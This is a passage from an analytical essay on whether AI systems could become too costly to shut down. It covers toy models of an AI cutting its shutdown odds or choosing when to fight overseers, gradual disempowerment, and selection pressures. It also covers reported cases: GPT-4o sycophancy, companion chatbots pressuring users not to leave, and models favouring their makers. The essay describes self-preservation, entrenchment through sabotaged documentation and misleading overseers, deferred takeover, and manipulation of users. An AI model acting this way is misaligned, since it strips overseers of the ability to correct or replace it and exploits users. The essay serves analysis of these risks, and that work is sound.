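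Saklakov treats the chance of shutdown, q, as fixed. An AI that deliberately entrenches itself is trying to reduce q, and the same formulas show how much it would gain. If it makes itself so hard to replace that q falls from 1% to 0.1%, compliance becomes worth about 91 steps of reward instead of 50. Those 91 steps are more than four-fifths of what it could gain by winning a fight without losing any reward in it. It would now fight only if it expected to lose less than about 8 steps of reward in the fight. If q fell below roughly one in 10,000, it wouldn't fight even if the fight itself took away no reward, because taking control would use up a step in which it could have earned reward.

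The model also assumes that the AI always wins. Suppose instead that it might lose and get nothing, and that fighting has no other downside. Before entrenchment, it should fight if its chance of winning is above about 51%. Afterwards, the threshold is about 92%. An AI that put its chance of winning at 75% would therefore fight before entrenchment but not after. This is the best formal support for the claim that entrenchment is safer, but it depends on entrenchment taking little effort and being hard to notice. If the attempt made people suspicious, q would rise instead of falling.

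Saklakov adds the overseers to the model as a second player. If both sides know each other's incentives, peace can last only if the AI would do worse by fighting. Otherwise, the overseers will expect an attack and shut the AI down first. Saklakov mostly expects good design to make fighting worse for the AI, by giving it goals that penalise harming people. Entrenchment could produce the same peace with a misaligned AI, because the AI would have less to gain from a fight and the overseers would have more to lose from a shutdown. But this would be safe only while neither side's position changed. An AI that was still growing more capable might comply now and fight once it was sure to win.

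Saklakov also overstates the earlier work, writing that an optimal policy avoids shutdown for "almost all" rewards. Turner and colleagues' result is weaker. With four possible end states, for example, being off is optimal for a quarter of the ways to arrange the rewards.

### A reason may not be enough

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper later called "Instrumental Divergence", Gallow uses decision theory to test whether agents with random desires would tend to pursue Bostrom's convergent means, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources. According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow finds only that such agents lean towards keeping their options open, keeping their current desires and leaving less of the future to chance. This result does not support a general drive for power.

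A critic replied to Gallow that more control over the future is very valuable for the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would choose it. Their positions are closer on entrenchment than they look. An AI whose future depends on its overseers' next decision has left a great deal to chance, and being switched off would end its options, so both considerations favour making removal less likely. But they only shift the odds, and the balance could favour the opposite choice if entrenchment tied the AI to years of work that did nothing for its goals.

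Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. The choice of account can matter for a system facing replacement, because staying on may give its goal a better chance than leaving the work undone, but a worse chance than being replaced by a more capable successor with the same goal.

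Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but doubts that much follows from this. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals too, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Thorstad argues that showing AI will disempower humanity requires showing that it will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, almost regardless of the harm to everyone else, and that the theorems don't come close to showing this.

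This objection is weaker against entrenchment than against a violent takeover. Thorstad contrasts robbing a bank with hoping to be paid every month, and making oneself hard to replace is much closer to the second. An AI with ordinary scruples might refuse to attack anyone but still advise against buying a rival product. Each step is small, and the AI could justify it to itself or its overseers as good for the customer. But a smaller step also takes less to outweigh, so a modest preference for honesty, or for leaving people in charge, might be enough to stop an AI from misleading its overseers about what a replacement would cost.

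Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume too little about the people who design AI. Turner and colleagues show that rearranging the rewards of a harmless system would often produce a harmful one. But developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, so the result shows only that they need to use some judgment. Defenders can reply that developers choose only what to reward, and the AI may end up with different goals. Thorstad agrees that training for one thing can produce a system that internally aims at another, but takes this as a reason to expect advanced AI to be more complex than the models suggest, perhaps with a better grasp of why disempowering people is wrong. The theorems can't settle this disagreement because it depends on what training produces.

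Thorstad also complains that some of the dangers in these models have simple fixes. Entrenchment seems to have one too, since overseers could keep a substitute ready and test it regularly. That would cut the removal cost in the freight example by more than half. But they would have to pay for the substitute every year, even when nothing went wrong, and the AI might be advising them on whether it was worth the money.

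### Would the goal last long enough?

Entrenchment takes time, so a system has to keep the goal that motivates it to entrench itself. Bostrom argued that it would, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but doesn't require it to keep those goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it hasn't yet failed before it abandons the goal and no longer has the goal afterwards.

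A critic in the forum discussion of Southan and colleagues' *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall never gets painted. On their view, Marian is never irrational, but the critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she is giving it up.

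The critic seems to be right about most of the systems that worry AI researchers. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible over its whole lifetime will consider the paperclips it would fail to make after changing its goal. Other commenters suggested that the timing problem affects only agents that consider nothing beyond their next action, though Southan rejects that reading. They seem to disagree about what having a goal involves. If it includes caring now about what happens later, an AI with a goal has a reason now not to abandon it.

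Southan also describes the claim as narrow. The claim is only that instrumental rationality alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will preserve its goals. Preserving a goal is usually useful, and an AI might do it for other reasons, for example because training produced goals that resist change. But a capable AI could still let people change its goals. Overseers could then retrain it and keep it working, which might be far less disruptive than removing it. They couldn't do this with an AI that was both indispensable and attached to its goals.

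### What an entrenched system has to lose

A system that runs the ports, the power grid and the payroll also depends on them, because it needs electricity, replacement chips and people to maintain its data centres. The more influence it has gained through ordinary institutions, the more it would lose if they collapsed. This makes the ending of Christiano's essay, in which influence-seeking systems turn on people during a chain of failures, seem less likely. To protect their influence, the systems might watch each other and try to prevent the first failure.

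A misaligned AI that had made itself indispensable would not necessarily avoid causing a crisis forever. It might expect people to take back control eventually and decide that a crisis was its best chance to stop them. It might also gain from a crisis that hurt its rivals more than itself. Military commanders in early twentieth-century China had positions to lose when central authority broke down, but many became warlords. Much depends on whether the AI could keep itself running without human help, because until then a collapse would probably shut it down too.

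The objection also makes some kinds of entrenchment less attractive to the AI. If removing it would wreck the grid, it would lose its own power supply, so it has little reason to allow that damage while it still hopes to come back. But the objection gives it no reason to stop making itself needed. A misaligned system that feared collapse would try to keep ports running smoothly and wages arriving on time. This work would make it more valuable each year and raise v, as the same work would for an AI with no hidden goal.

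## The case that dependence grows without any plan

The ports in the freight example could have become just as dependent on an AI with no hidden goal. The port authority gives the AI scheduler more work because it performs well, two planners retire, and nobody renews the licence for the old software. Ordinary decisions like these could raise the cost of removing the AI from $1 billion to $20 billion in two years. If dependence grows like this anyway, a scheming AI isn't needed to explain it.

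Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government through a long series of small steps, without any AI seeking power. Each system could do exactly what its users asked. They cover more than shutdown, but much of their argument also explains why C would rise.

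### Falling behind the neighbours

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make decisions about investments, supplies and prices faster and better than people do. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. AI labour is also easier to expand, because training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing it uses. Investors would therefore favour companies that automate.

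Competition also changes v, the value lost per day without the system, because that loss depends on what everyone else is using. If only one port has an AI scheduler, switching it off makes that port as slow as its neighbours. Once every port has one, a port that switches its scheduler off becomes the slowest on the coast and loses ships to the others, so v is higher for the same scheduler. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, similarly argue that a government that removed AI from its military would be weaker than rivals that kept theirs. They expect people to lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

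Much of this part of v would disappear if all the ports switched off their AI together, since none would lose ships to the others, but getting them to agree is difficult. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability rules and rewards for reliability can change which choices are profitable.

### How the alternatives disappear

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that as people rely on AI, they lose the skills they would need to take over again. They compare the result to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without enormous harm. They give no measurements of this loss. The decline in doctors' unaided tumour detection is the kind of evidence they need, but it comes from a single task.

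The loss can begin before the AI arrives, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to take over a profession in five years, students avoid the field and employers stop training new staff. The shortage of trained people is then a reason to buy the AI. T, the time until a substitute works, can therefore rise before anyone has installed the system. It rises even if the forecast is wrong, because the shortage remains when the AI turns out to be disappointing.

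Fallback systems can disappear even when everyone calculates correctly. Suppose a shipping company spends $3 million a year on a team that can plan routes by hand if its AI fails. Each year there is a 2% chance of a serious failure, which would cost the company $100 million if it had no such team. The team saves the company $2 million a year on average, less than it costs, so the company disbands it. But without the team, a failure would also cost the company's customers $200 million. Counting their losses, the team saves an average of $6 million a year, twice what it costs. A company that kept the team anyway would have to charge more than its rivals or accept lower profits.

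Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a fallback also has to be independent of the failure it protects against. A second AI built on the same model could fail in the same circumstances. If overseers came to suspect the model itself, they would have to remove the fallback too.

### When AI needs more AI

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI could start by writing emails and handling paperwork and end up running supply chains too complex for people to manage. Once AI determines how fast work moves, organisations need more AI just to keep up. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem in oversight, since a government that wanted to review its AI systems' decisions might need another AI to do so.

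Suppose the port's scheduler handles 200 ships a week, up from 40 when people did the job. A second AI writes contracts fast enough to match, and a third checks the other two for mistakes. If the scheduler were switched off, someone would have to connect the other two systems to its replacement, which adds to M, and the contract system might keep promising berths that no one had scheduled, which adds to D. The retired planners could not take over even with their skills intact, because they never handled more than 40 ships a week. Butler's treatise made the same point about steam power, which had let the population outgrow the old way of life.

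### People with something to lose

People who benefit from AI will defend it without any AI asking them to. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose regulation that threatens their future profits, and that some people are trying to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with AI.

Governments could acquire a similar interest. A state that gets most of its money by taxing people's work has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If AI did most of the work, that money would come from AI profits instead, much as some states rely on oil revenue. Such a government would cut its own revenue by switching the systems off. It might use the revenue to support people who had lost their jobs to AI, but their incomes would then also depend on the systems, which would make them harder to switch off.

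### Would people let it happen?

One reason for doubt is that labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, despite all the machines introduced in that time. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and freed people for more complex ones, while AI could take over those too. Their argument is much weaker if people remain better than AI at many kinds of work.

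Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their feedback loops only ever make things worse. Jedlička expects people to notice and organise against the process, which could slow or reverse it. Beliefs about AI can also affect the outcome, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail because customers rush to withdraw their money. If people believe automation is inevitable, training could decline faster, while a belief that it is dangerous could lead them to pay for fallbacks.

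Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder to resist dependence on AI. But they don't show that resistance would fail, so their argument shows a pressure towards dependence but not that dependence is inevitable. People might also resist unevenly, fighting to keep AI out of schools and courts while hardly noticing its spread through freight and payroll.

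### Selection without intent

Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without trying to survive. The drug kills the vulnerable ones, and the resistant ones multiply. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. AI systems might become hard to remove in a similar way. This would fall between accident and design, since the systems would have traits that protect them but no plan to protect themselves.

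Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it could happen. Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from each other. AI systems differ because companies adapt them to different jobs.
- **Retention:** later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse the designs and data that worked before.
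- **Differential fitness:** some kinds spread more than others. Customers keep some AI systems and drop others.

Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to deactivate with one that people have built tightly into their daily operations. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so the second survives and spreads, even if it didn't intend to. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get inside a grazing animal. Without any plan, the fluke makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where the animal will eat them both.

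We can test the argument with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 organisations each use one AI system, and half of the systems are hard to remove. Every year the organisations drop 30% of the easy systems but only 10% of the hard ones. The share of hard-to-remove systems after ten years depends on how the organisations choose replacements.

| How organisations choose replacements | Systems that are hard to remove after ten years |
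|---|---|
| They copy the mix of systems still in use | 93% |
| They choose both kinds equally often | 72% |
| They choose only systems that are easy to remove | 17% |

Selection has a strong effect if organisations copy whichever systems have survived. It has less effect if they choose hard-to-remove and easy-to-remove systems equally often, because survival then has no influence on which systems they adopt next. In that case, the share of hard-to-remove systems never rises above 75%. If organisations insist on systems that are easy to remove, the hard-to-remove ones gradually disappear, even though each is less likely than an easy one to be removed in any given year.

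Boudry and Friederich make a version of this objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. Lewontin's conditions also hold for dogs, but many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. The result depends on who does the selecting and what they want. Developers decide which AI systems to build and release, so Boudry and Friederich call AI domesticated. They don't claim this makes AI safe, since an army could select AI systems for being lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human control.

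Developers can reject a model that they catch lying about its replacement. They are less likely to reject one for fitting closely into its customers' work, because customers are often paying for that fit. Selection would favour systems that are easy to remove only if buyers or regulators cared enough about ease of removal to give up some convenience.

Another weakness of the argument from selection is that selection can build up only the traits that later models inherit, such as a tendency to recommend more integration or to write rules that nobody else can follow. Much of what makes a system hard to remove lies outside the system. The hospital depends on its scheduler partly because the pharmacy plans around it and the people who used to draw up the rota have retired. Copying the scheduler to another hospital wouldn't copy any of that.

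In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about both breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which they don't. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders mostly chose traits that didn't affect their control over the animals. Developers, however, select AI for capability, and more capable systems may be harder to control. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that developers judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

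An AI could also hide its selfishness to pass the tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so selection has not explained how it became selfish. But their reply doesn't apply to a system that becomes hard to remove by being convenient, because that system has nothing to hide.

Müller and colleagues also point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. This could lead to an ecosystem scenario, but those systems would be hard to remove because people couldn't find or stop every copy, which is a different problem from depending on a system that people could easily switch off.

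### What a scheming AI would add

On this view, shutting AI down may well become too disruptive even if no AI schemes to make it so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, accordingly lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many systems.

On this view, the shutdown condition also has a gap, because it compares C only with the harm a misaligned system would do. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disaster that could happen even if no individual system were misaligned. The probability p would then be close to zero for every system, and overseers who followed the rule would leave them all on.

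A misaligned AI could still entrench itself deliberately. Dependence that grows by itself gives it much of what it would otherwise have to work for, as Christiano's essay also suggested. In Hendrycks's account, competition first leads companies to hand over decisions, which they stop checking after months or years without a mistake. "Especially savvy agents" only later work their way into power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives.

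The two processes can also strengthen each other. Suppose the AI that schedules freight deliberately lets its documentation go out of date, so that replacing it takes 30 days longer. If the ports would lose $50 million a day without it, this adds $1.5 billion to the cost of removing it. If the ports, unaware of the sabotage, come to rely on the AI more and would lose $100 million a day, the same delay adds $3 billion.

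But unplanned dependence can also make sabotage unnecessary. If an organisation is already getting rid of its own fallbacks, a misaligned AI that interfered would risk exposure for little gain, and it might do better to work well and wait. It would have more reason to interfere in an organisation that kept a trained team and a tested substitute, because it could not count on people there to make it indispensable.

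## The case that developers, not models, create the lock-in

The company that sells the hospital its scheduler earns money only while the hospital keeps using it, so it has an obvious reason to make leaving expensive. It also controls much of what makes leaving expensive, including how the model is trained. On this view, when an AI seems to be making itself hard to replace, the cause is the company's effort to keep its customers.

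The strongest argument for this view is that companies have a well-known motive to keep their customers, whereas a model's motive to keep its users is conjecture. Companies acted on that motive long before AI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites research from 2002 which found that some online stockbrokers made it much harder for customers to leave than others did. This did not require the brokers' software to have goals of its own. Similarly, if a company trains a chatbot to give replies that bring people back, the chatbot may flatter users and plead with them to stay without having any goal that outlasts the conversation. The argument for deliberate entrenchment would then fail, because it assumes that the model has such a goal.

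### Four ways to keep a customer

After a year of conversations, a chatbot may have stored someone's allergies, their children's names and part of an unfinished novel. A customer who switches to a rival has to supply all of this again, which adds to the migration cost M, and the rival's answers will be worse until it catches up, which lengthens T. Wu cites an argument that people who can't take their data with them also have less bargaining power when prices rise.

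Proprietary tools have a similar effect on businesses. Many AI systems now work as agents that carry out tasks through other software, and a developer can make the connections to that software work only with its own models. A customer who leaves has to rebuild and test them, which raises M and T. If automated jobs fail when the old service stops, D rises too.

Personality design raises v, because people who enjoy a chatbot's manner lose something when it is replaced, even if the replacement does the work just as well. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a particular friend may never accept a substitute, in which case T is infinite.

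Training on user approval also makes a chatbot more valuable to its users, or at least makes it seem so to them. Companies ask people to rate replies and use the ratings to train later versions. People approve of good answers, but they also approve of flattery. Users who keep hearing that their ideas are brilliant may value the chatbot more without getting more out of it.

Most of these methods tie customers to a company rather than to one of its models. Suppose a law firm with 200 staff wants to replace its AI assistant and would lose $10,000 for each day it had no working assistant.

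| | Move to a rival | Move to the same company's next model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time to re-enter instructions and history | $120,000 | $0 |
| Rebuilding or retesting connections | $300,000 | $40,000 |
| Lost value while the replacement settles in (v × T) | $300,000 (30 days) | $20,000 (2 days) |
| Removal cost (C) | $720,000 | $60,000 |

In this invented example, the firm could replace a suspect model with another from the same company for a twelfth of the $720,000 it would cost to leave the whole model lineage, the company's line of successive models. That helps only if the fault lies in that one model. If the company's training methods caused the problem, the next model might share it, and the firm would have to pay the full $720,000 to leave the lineage.

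### How flattery got into GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by Wu's count it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. An update in April 2025 made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's account explains how training can produce this. The company scores the model's replies using several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of its users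 made the problem worse.

Some expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, its other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

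*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of a ChatGPT update. One, which staff called HH, stood out in trials because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway.

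User approval therefore influenced the update twice, first through ratings that shaped the replies during training, and then through return visits that helped decide which version the public got. This is the kind of selection Hendrycks describes, with OpenAI doing the selecting. HH had an advantage because people came back to it, whether or not it had goals of its own.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is partly fair, since people do return to tools that work. But commercial pressure continued after the episode. In October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a safer model, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

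### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. During the launch, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users began protesting under the hashtag #keep4o within hours, and within days OpenAI let paying customers choose GPT-4o again.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another, who ran a creative business, called the sudden loss a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so these figures describe the protesters and not GPT-4o's users in general.

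The reprieve lasted six months. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back partly because users needed more time to move their work. Since then it had given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and more settings for warmth, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In the formula, OpenAI had lowered v by adding some of what people missed to the replacements, and customers had been able to adapt before the old model was removed.

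The protesters rejected this reasoning. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that one petition called the 0.1% figure misleading because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users couldn't select GPT-4o. About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. By October 2026, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, but OpenAI had not restored it.

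The protests don't entirely fit the view that companies create lock-in to keep customers. OpenAI benefited from people's attachment to GPT-4o while that model was its main product, but the attachment became a nuisance once the company wanted them to use GPT-5. A company planning for loyalty would want people to love ChatGPT rather than one version of it, so the attachment to GPT-4o in particular looks more like a side effect of OpenAI's choices than something it planned.

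A critic named Terre argued, according to VentureBeat, that GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people that it led them to resist its retirement. That could be true even if GPT-4o had no wish to survive, because training on approval could create the same attachment. It would be better evidence of a motive if GPT-4o raised the subject itself and urged users to oppose its own retirement but not that of other models. Merely agreeing with users who were already upset would be more sycophancy.

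### Chatbots that object to goodbyes

Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner, so their developers have an especially direct commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot before the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app and checked the replies for emotional pressure.

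| App | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The five apps other than Flourish averaged 37.4%. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed they would suffer if left alone. Others described physically holding the user back or ignored the goodbye.

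De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and choose a farewell message. The chatbot gave either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After pleas such as "I exist solely for you", they stayed for 42 seconds.

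People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The researchers checked 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it. Talking for an extra minute falls far short of dependence, which these tactics could even reduce.

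Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. Its score of zero in the audit shows that an AI companion can let people leave, and De Freitas and colleagues take it as support for the view that the designer's aims matter. But Flourish differs from the other apps in more than its aims. Several of the others let users create the characters, so some of the attempts to keep people chatting may come from those characters, or from the fiction the models were trained on. The audit can't show that any company asked for this behavior. The replies also don't show that the models want to avoid being switched off, since ending a chat doesn't remove the model.

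### Models that favour their makers

A company could also benefit if its AI steered customers away from rivals. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning, then compared the rankings with the products' results on standard tests. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than those results justified, and OpenAI's models were the most biased. A model would average 0.2 if, for example, it placed its own company's product one position too high in one ranking out of five and ranked it correctly in the other four.

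The bias is small, though it could matter if millions of buyers asked. It also favoured the company's products in general, as the commercial explanation predicts. But we can't tell from a ranking whether the company trained the bias in deliberately or the model picked it up some other way.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) came closer to finding the cause in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to put one of two AI names next to each word. In the public chat apps, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude paired their own names with the pleasant words and their rivals' names with the unpleasant ones for 87% to 98% of the list. The preference vanished when the researchers used GPT-4o through the interface for software developers. That version often couldn't correctly identify itself, because it lacked the opening instruction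 that identifies the model in ChatGPT.

The researchers then told GPT-4o either that it was ChatGPT or that it was Gemini. It strongly favoured GPT in the first case and Gemini in the second. Its preference between OpenAI and Google switched in the same way, and so did some of its practical advice. As ChatGPT, it rated a hospital chatbot slightly safer if the product ran on GPT, and as Gemini it gave the higher safety rating to a product that ran on Gemini.

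If training had built a loyalty to OpenAI into GPT-4o, that loyalty should not have shifted so easily. The model seems instead to have learned a general link between "me" and "good", which is some evidence against the idea that companies deliberately train their models to favour the brand. The result isn't evidence of a plan to survive either, since the task was mostly word matching. But a company that sells a chatbot usually tells the model who it is, so the model may favour the company even if the company didn't intend it.

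Companies can also ask models to steer users toward particular products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran experiments in which models recommended products because of a sponsorship. A user request of about 30 tokens removed the effect in all twelve models. Users can protect themselves with such a request, but many won't know they need to.

### Whether it would resist its own successor

A company benefits when customers stay with any of its models, but a model protecting itself would have a reason to resist being replaced by its maker's next model as well as by a rival's. Some experiments now let language models choose whether to resist replacement. Other decisions could also help distinguish the company's commercial motive from a model's self-preservation.

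| Decision on which the AI gives advice | Advice that would serve the company | Advice that would protect the model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a rival's model | Against | Against |
| Replace it with its maker's newer model | In favour | Against |
| Buy access to the same model from another supplier | Against | No objection |
| Keep the model but cancel paid extras | Against | No objection |

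If an AI argues only against rivals, the advice is much weaker evidence of self-preservation, because the company benefits from it as well.

Advice against a newer model would be more suspicious, but it could still have an innocent cause. The newer model might be worse at the job, or the AI might be agreeing with a customer who dislikes change. Advice in favour of a newer model wouldn't prove that the AI had no motive of its own. Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, for example, has little reason to resist a successor it designed itself. A model might also support upgrades because its maker trained it to.

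The companies show little loyalty to individual models. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 warmer in response to users who missed GPT-4o, but withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT less than four weeks after withdrawing GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some business customers pay to train a custom version of a model, but under OpenAI's published schedule these versions are shut down along with the original models. A company that retires its products this quickly is protecting its hold on customers rather than any particular model.

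### Taking the memories elsewhere

Competition can also weaken lock-in, because companies also want to attract their rivals' customers. Anthropic, for example, offers a tool for moving a user's stored memories into its assistant, Claude. The user pastes a request into the old assistant asking it to write out what it has stored, then gives the answer to Claude. This reduces M and T for anyone who stays mainly because of what the old assistant has stored about them. It works even if the old company does nothing to help, as long as its chatbot answers the request fully.

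Moving a personality is harder. Lai found few posts from people who had taken their companion to another service, and suggests that many couldn't imagine doing so because they saw it as inseparable from GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users did try to recreate theirs. But Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI withdrew from its developer service the version that most closely matched the one in ChatGPT. The most recent dated version still available there was from November 2024 and predated several of the updates that users had come to know.

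A company can make retirement less final by keeping the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. 量子位 reports that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. In July 2026 a group of campaigners asked OpenAI to promise, at a minimum, not to delete GPT-4o. Such a promise would limit the damage from a mistaken shutdown, because overseers who later found that the model was harmless could bring it back instead of waiting for a substitute.

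## The case that AI models are too easy to replace

When a company makes its AI difficult to leave, rivals that want its customers try to make switching easy. If they succeed, no single model can become indispensable, however hard its developer or the model itself tries to make it so.

Close rivals keep both T and M small in the formula for the removal cost, so that cost would be low even for an AI that does vital work.

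This objection challenges the fifth premise of the argument for deliberate entrenchment, that a system can make itself harder to remove. A model could write obscure code or advise against a rival product, but it can't stop other companies from building good models. It may also have too little time, since many models don't stay popular for the two years that the freight AI had to entrench itself.

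### How readily customers switch

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through a single connection. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked its usage from January to April 2025. Customers took up improved models quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks of each release. Four popular apps, two for coding and two for chatting with characters, each used a mix of models.

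Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended this work to the end of the year. The most-used model typically kept its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point. None of December's ten most-used models had existed ten months earlier.

The market has also become less concentrated. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000, two equal firms score 5,000, and five score 2,000. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the score for language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The best models are often close in ability too. The investor Tunguz notes that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 60 on one index, within a point of each other.

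Developers also force customers to switch models by retiring old ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and then GPT-5.1 in early 2026. A business that expects to switch every year or so has a reason to keep its tests and instructions ready for the next model, which keeps the migration cost M low.

But OpenRouter's customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy. Fradkin points out that its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and are skewed towards coding and character chat. An app that offers several models may also have many users who each rely on one. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others sent over 90% of their usage to one model. These firms could probably switch, but few used a second model enough to show that it could take over.

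*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from OpenRouter's records. Most groups of new users soon left, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, were still using it five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that a model keeps customers when it is the first to solve a problem they care about, because they then build their systems around it. That is plausible, but staying with a model for five months doesn't show that leaving would have been hard. Most of the authors also work for OpenRouter, which profits when customers want access to many models.

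Customers often keep using expensive models when much cheaper ones are available. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, in which closed models handled about 80% of tokens. They cost around six times as much as models with downloadable weights, which reached about 90% of their performance. The expense and effort of switching could explain this, but so could the performance gap, if it determines whether code works. Some firms do switch when the savings are large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the much cheaper DeepSeek.

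### Letting AI do the moving

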